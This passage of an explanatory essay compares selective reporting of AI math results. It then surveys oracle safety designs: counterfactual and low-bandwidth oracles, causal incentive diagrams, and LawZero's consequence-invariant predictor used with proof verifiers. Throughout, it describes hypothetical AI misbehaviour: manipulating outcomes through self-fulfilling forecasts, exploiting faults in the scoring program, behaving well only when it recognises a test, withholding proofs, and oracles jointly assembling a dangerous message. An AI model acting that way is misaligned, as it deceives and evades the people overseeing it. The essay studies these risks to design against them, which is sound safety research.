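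| | FrontierMath Erdős | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problems | An outside mathematician | OpenAI's staff |
| Problems attempted | 68 | About 4,000 |
| What people see | Every outcome | Results that staff considered significant |
| Proofs checked in Lean | All accepted solutions | 42 per cent |
| A special case of the problem | Counts as a failure | May be published |

The selection does not make any of OpenAI's theorems less true. A mathematician who wants to use one and has a Lean proof of the right statement need not know how many other problems the model failed to solve. The selection matters to people who want to know how capable the model is or which areas of mathematics AI is about to transform. The 372 published groups are about 9 per cent of the 4,000, and the full solutions are about 6 per cent. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9 per cent with a rate of 45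 per cent in an earlier announcement. Even these figures are uncertain, because staff may have left out some correct solutions that they found less interesting.

Outsiders also cannot tell what else the model could have shown them, the condition Dye identified. OpenAI says a single AI agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises people to treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

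The special cases come closest to what Bob was worried about. People asked one question and received the answer to a narrower one. If the model chose the narrower question, it was suggesting theorems, even though people had posed the original problem. The manuscripts also include consequences and companion results that go beyond the problems as posed. Epoch's checking program allows none of this, because it accepts only a proof or disproof of the exact statement people gave it.

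OpenAI could settle much of the doubt about its model's success rate without releasing the model. Mathematicians could pick 100 problems at random from a public list, and an outside observer could watch the model attempt them and report every outcome. If the problems were about as hard as OpenAI's own and the published rate was typical, the model should fully solve around six.

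## Answerers built to have no stake in their effects

A verifier, a fixed list of theorems and a random draw all limit what an AI with a wrong goal can do. Some researchers have instead tried to change the goal itself. They aim only to make the AI indifferent to what happens after people read its answers, not to teach it human values, so that it gains nothing from steering events.

### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

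Accuracy is the obvious thing to reward in an oracle, but rewarding it can give the oracle a reason to change the world. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence because of the prediction, and the company goes bankrupt.

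An oracle scored on accuracy might prefer a forecast that causes the event it predicts. Suppose a company has a 5 per cent chance of going bankrupt, and publishing a forecast of 5 per cent doesn't change this. If the oracle publishes 99 per cent instead, investors flee and the chance rises to 99 per cent. The oracle's penalty is the square of the difference between its forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for bankruptcy and 0 for survival. Its average penalty is 0.0475 if it forecasts 5 per cent, but only 0.0099 if it forecasts 99 per cent. It does better by ruining the company, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Either forecast matches the real chance once published, so the oracle's record would show nothing wrong.

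### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it would get the highest possible reward if people released it, and at least one of its possible answers would lead them to do so. People could switch it off before they read its answer and never reward it. It would then have no reason to manipulate them, but also no reason to answer correctly. Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads:

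1. People ask for a number F that they can measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle gives an answer o without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. With a small probability, say 1 in 100, the answer stays hidden from everyone. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle for being close.
4. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and is switched off, and only then do people read the answer.

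The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if people read it. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle expects the best score when it reports its true expectation of F. One such rule is the squared error with a minus sign, S = −(F − o)².

The oracle's answer affects its score only when the answer is hidden, so its best answer is what it expects to happen if nobody reads it. In the bankruptcy example, a hidden forecast cannot frighten investors, so the company's risk stays at 5 per cent whatever the oracle writes. The oracle therefore forecasts 5 per cent, which still loses only 0.0475 points on average, while a forecast of 99 per cent would now lose about 0.93.

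Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. Consider a company that would have made 6. An oracle rewarded for accuracy in the ordinary way could predict 10.5, which would come true:

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

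The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, but the company makes 7.8 because people read the prediction. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on the answers people read. This gap results from the design, because the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody heard its forecast, and people can only use a forecast they have heard.

The design also restricts which questions people can ask. An automatic system must be able to score the answer, and the oracle must be unable to manipulate that system. If people want to know whether a medical treatment works, they have to test the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

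### Choosing from a list of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is rewarded for answers that people do read. They limit it to a list of answers they already consider safe, such as the names of companies on a stock exchange. If they cannot check every answer, they can estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and allow only shorter answers.

Suppose people ask which of n stocks will do best over the next week. If the oracle's choice finishes in place r, its reward could be

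R = (n − r) / (n − 1).

With five stocks, the oracle earns 1 for naming the best, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. People can also ask for judgements that are hard to score. To find the most promising research project, they could fund the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

This oracle can still make its answers come true. If it names a small company, investors may buy enough of its stock to put it first. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if nobody read it. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

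The oracle must also treat each question as a separate episode, optimizing only for the reward from its current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are safe individually but dangerous together. Several oracles could also produce such a combination. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits but need a ten-bit answer, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If people can score only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, perhaps without communicating, as with Christiano's provers. Armstrong and O'Rourke would have people score the first half and shut down the first oracle before they start the second.

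If every answer on the list is harmless, asking the oracle a single question is safe whatever its goal, because the worst it can do is mislead people without harming them. But a short list can still include a harmful answer, as Alice's question about two policies showed.

### Where the incentive goes

Everitt and colleagues analyse such designs by drawing arrows between an AI's decision, the things it might affect and its reward. They first remove arrows that carry information the AI doesn't need for its decision. Under their rule, the AI can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of the remaining arrows leads from that thing to the reward. It can act on that incentive only if a chain also leads from its decision to that thing.

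For an oracle, the decision is its answer. The table shows the two arrows that matter, with the low-bandwidth oracle added for comparison:

| Arrangement | Can the answer affect the world? | Can the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer hidden | No | Yes |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Yes, through the listed answers | Yes |

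The counterfactual oracle can influence the world only when people read its answer, but it has an incentive to do so only when the answer is hidden. The low-bandwidth oracle has both the ability and the incentive, but fewer answers to choose from.

The analysis depends on the diagram being correct, and designers can miss an arrow. Everitt and colleagues mention that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code, which a player could in principle use to change the score. Similarly, a hidden answer might exploit a fault in the program that scores it. The oracle would have an incentive to look for such a fault, because it is still rewarded for a high score when its answer is hidden.

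### LawZero's disinterested predictor

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an AI that maximises its reward, and design the reward so that the AI gains nothing by steering outcomes. LawZero, a research organisation developing an idea from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to train an AI that doesn't pursue outcomes at all. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) contrast this approach with earlier oracle research, which tried to contain a superintelligence that already had goals.

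The predictor receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Before training, the designers sort the data into two kinds. Measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. The data would state that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but would not state the claim itself as a fact. The predictor has to work out whether the claim is true. LawZero hopes the predictor will learn to explain why people lie or seek power without learning to imitate them.

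Training then moves the predictor towards the probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from some starting assumptions and a fixed dataset. The training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that no part of it may favour one version of the predictor over another because of the effects of its answers.

This rules out some ordinary practices. Suppose a company releases two versions of a forecasting model for a month and keeps the one that makes fewer errors. If one version's predictions of bankruptcy cause the bankruptcies, the company may well keep that version. Under consequence-invariant training, the company would have to choose using only the fixed data, though it could add the month's outcomes to the data for a later predictor.

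The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. For the company at risk of bankruptcy, it could predict that publishing a forecast of 5 per cent would lead to a 5 per cent risk, and publishing 99 per cent to a 99 per cent risk. Either forecast would be accurate if published. A separate program, whose rules people can inspect, would then choose one, for instance the less harmful.

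Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Training is consequence-invariant if it would treat the predictor the same way after swapping possible futures that share the same past and are equally likely under the starting assumptions. They illustrate this with a counter that moves one step left or right at a time and tends to go the way the predictor forecasts. Because left and right are mirror images here, a consequence-invariant predictor that pushes the counter right at +5 must push it equally hard to the left at −5. That second push is away from +10, so the predictor cannot drive the counter to +10 from every starting point. It could still drive the counter to 0 from both sides, since 0 is its own mirror image, so the protection covers only outcomes that have a suitable counterpart.

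### The proof and its assumptions

Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor, which matches its target exactly, is consequence-invariant. A real predictor will only approximate its target, so they also need to limit the chance that training produces a dangerous one.

They call a predictor dangerous if, even with a guardrail, it would add too much risk of a specified harm. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely the harm is if people receive an answer and if they don't, and blocks the answer if the difference is too large. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, but also a 30 per cent chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the system returns "noprediction". A harmful answer can get past the guardrail only if the predictor underestimates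 the harm.

The main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained, randomly generated predictors are grouped by how far they are from the target. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, because it assumes that C exists and adds up the groups. The theorem is reassuring only if R and C are both small.

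Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Harming 100 users might require it to approve 100 dangerous replies for each user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 made any particular mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. They argue that C is small because training uses no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

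Bengio and colleagues present the 10^20,000 as an illustration and do not assume independence in the theorem, but the argument for a small R needs something like independence. A predictor that mistook emotional dependence for recovery might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If one predictor in 100 had that misunderstanding, R could be close to one in 100. They accept that a systematic error of this kind would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare. They also acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice.

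The safety argument also requires neutral starting assumptions and data, meaning that nobody selected them to cause harm. The guardrail must keep the total risk acceptable when the predictor is perfect, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to a serious danger. The theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or several predictors that interact.

### Evidence from experiments

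The paper on the disinterested predictor reports no experiments, and LawZero agrees that the assumptions need empirical testing. The experiment LawZero describes on its research page examines a different question, whether existing language models can detect disturbances in their own internal activity.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a test of R in which researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those of similar accuracy. Finding many would show that R is not small, but a search can miss rare cases, so finding none would not establish that R is small.

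Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment shows that ordinary training can produce counterfactual answers. But their network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and could only output a profit figure. It could not have planned an escape, so its good behaviour is no evidence of how an AI that could plan one would behave.

### What the training has to get right

Bob's first objection to Alice was that an oracle is only as safe as its goal. All three designs reduce what the goal has to include, but the objection still applies to each.

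The counterfactual oracle must value only its score on hidden answers. If it has instead learned to value accuracy in every case, and 1 answer in 100 is hidden, its best answer for the company that would have made 6 is about 10.2. People can test for this by building artificial markets in which they know both numbers. Training would also penalise the mistake, because 10.2 scores badly when the answer is hidden. An oracle with goals outside the market is harder to detect, because it might recognise the test, answer 6, and use its influence later on a question that matters more to those goals.

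The low-bandwidth oracle must aim only to do well on the current question. People could test for longer-term aims by giving it a series of questions in which a worse answer now would bring it more reward later. An oracle that kept giving the worse answer would fail the test.

The disinterested predictor must have no preference about the effects of its answers. People can inspect its training program as well as the finished system, and confirming that the program never uses what happened after release is much easier than finding a goal inside a neural network. But a network trained only to predict might still develop a goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue from their theorem that this is unlikely, and they also want the predictor to explain its answers through statements that people can audit. They concede that it may hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and that consequence-invariance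 in the full mathematical sense is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior".

All three goals are far easier to write down than human values, as Armstrong expected of oracles in general. The counterfactual oracle's reward can be written in one line. The tests also have known right answers, which tests of human values often lack. These advantages help with specifying the goal, but training still has to produce an AI that has it, which was also the difficulty with Christiano's reward buttons.

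### Adding them to a proof-only system

People who combine one of these designs with a verifier risk little if the training fails, because the verifier still rejects every invalid proof. The prover may then withhold proofs, as it might have without the design.

The counterfactual design suits proofs particularly well. With the verdict V(T, P) as the score, the prover's reward becomes

R = I × V(T, P).

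The verifier can score a hidden proof immediately, without waiting for events in the world. The answers also avoid the usual distortion from self-fulfilling predictions, because believing a theorem does not make it provable. People could apparently give a hidden theorem to a second prover too, since nothing the second prover did would change the first one's score.

A prover that cares only about this reward will send a proof whenever it has one. If the verdict is hidden, staying silent earns it nothing, and if people read the verdict, it gets 0 whether or not it sends the proof. Christiano's provers might withhold a proof in the hope of a reward from a later AI, but this prover has no reason to, provided that its interest really ends with the episode.

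If the prover cares even slightly about the outside world, however, the counterfactual reward deters silence less than Christiano's does. Suppose the prover values the reward for a proof at 100 and keeping people ignorant of the theorem at g. Christiano's scheme rewards every proof, so the prover gains from silence only if g is more than 100. Under the counterfactual reward, if people hide only 1 verdict in 100, silence forfeits an average of 1, and the prover gains from it if g is more than about 1.01. People could raise this threshold to 100 by hiding half of the verdicts, but they would then lose half of the results.

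All valid proofs score 1, so the reward also gives the prover no reason to prefer one to another. Even a tiny preference about the outside world could then decide which proof it sends. People would still need to destroy the proof unread.

The low-bandwidth design adds less, because a verdict is already a choice from a list of two. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise people to check each answer before they ask the next question, but a verifier can check only a 1. Separate episodes would still help, because a prover that cares only about the current theorem has no reason to withhold a proof in order to influence which theorem people choose next.

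A disinterested predictor could help people interpret a 0 from the prover. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could estimate the probability of a conjecture, and that a proof sketch might make the estimate more confident. Operators could ask it how likely a theorem is to have a proof of at most a million lines, and how likely the prover is to find one that exists. If the estimates were 90 per cent and 80 per cent, an honest prover would return 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and 0 with probability 0.28. If the cases were independent, an honest prover would have only about a three in a million chance of returning 0 for ten such theorems in a row, so the operators would have good reason to suspect a prover that did.

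But a prover that withheld only one important proof would probably escape notice, because an honest prover would also return 0 more than a quarter of the time. The verifier cannot check the predictor's estimates either. People could check whether about nine in ten of the theorems rated at 90 per cent turn out to have proofs when mathematicians later settle them, but a predictor could pass that test and still be wrong about the one theorem that matters.
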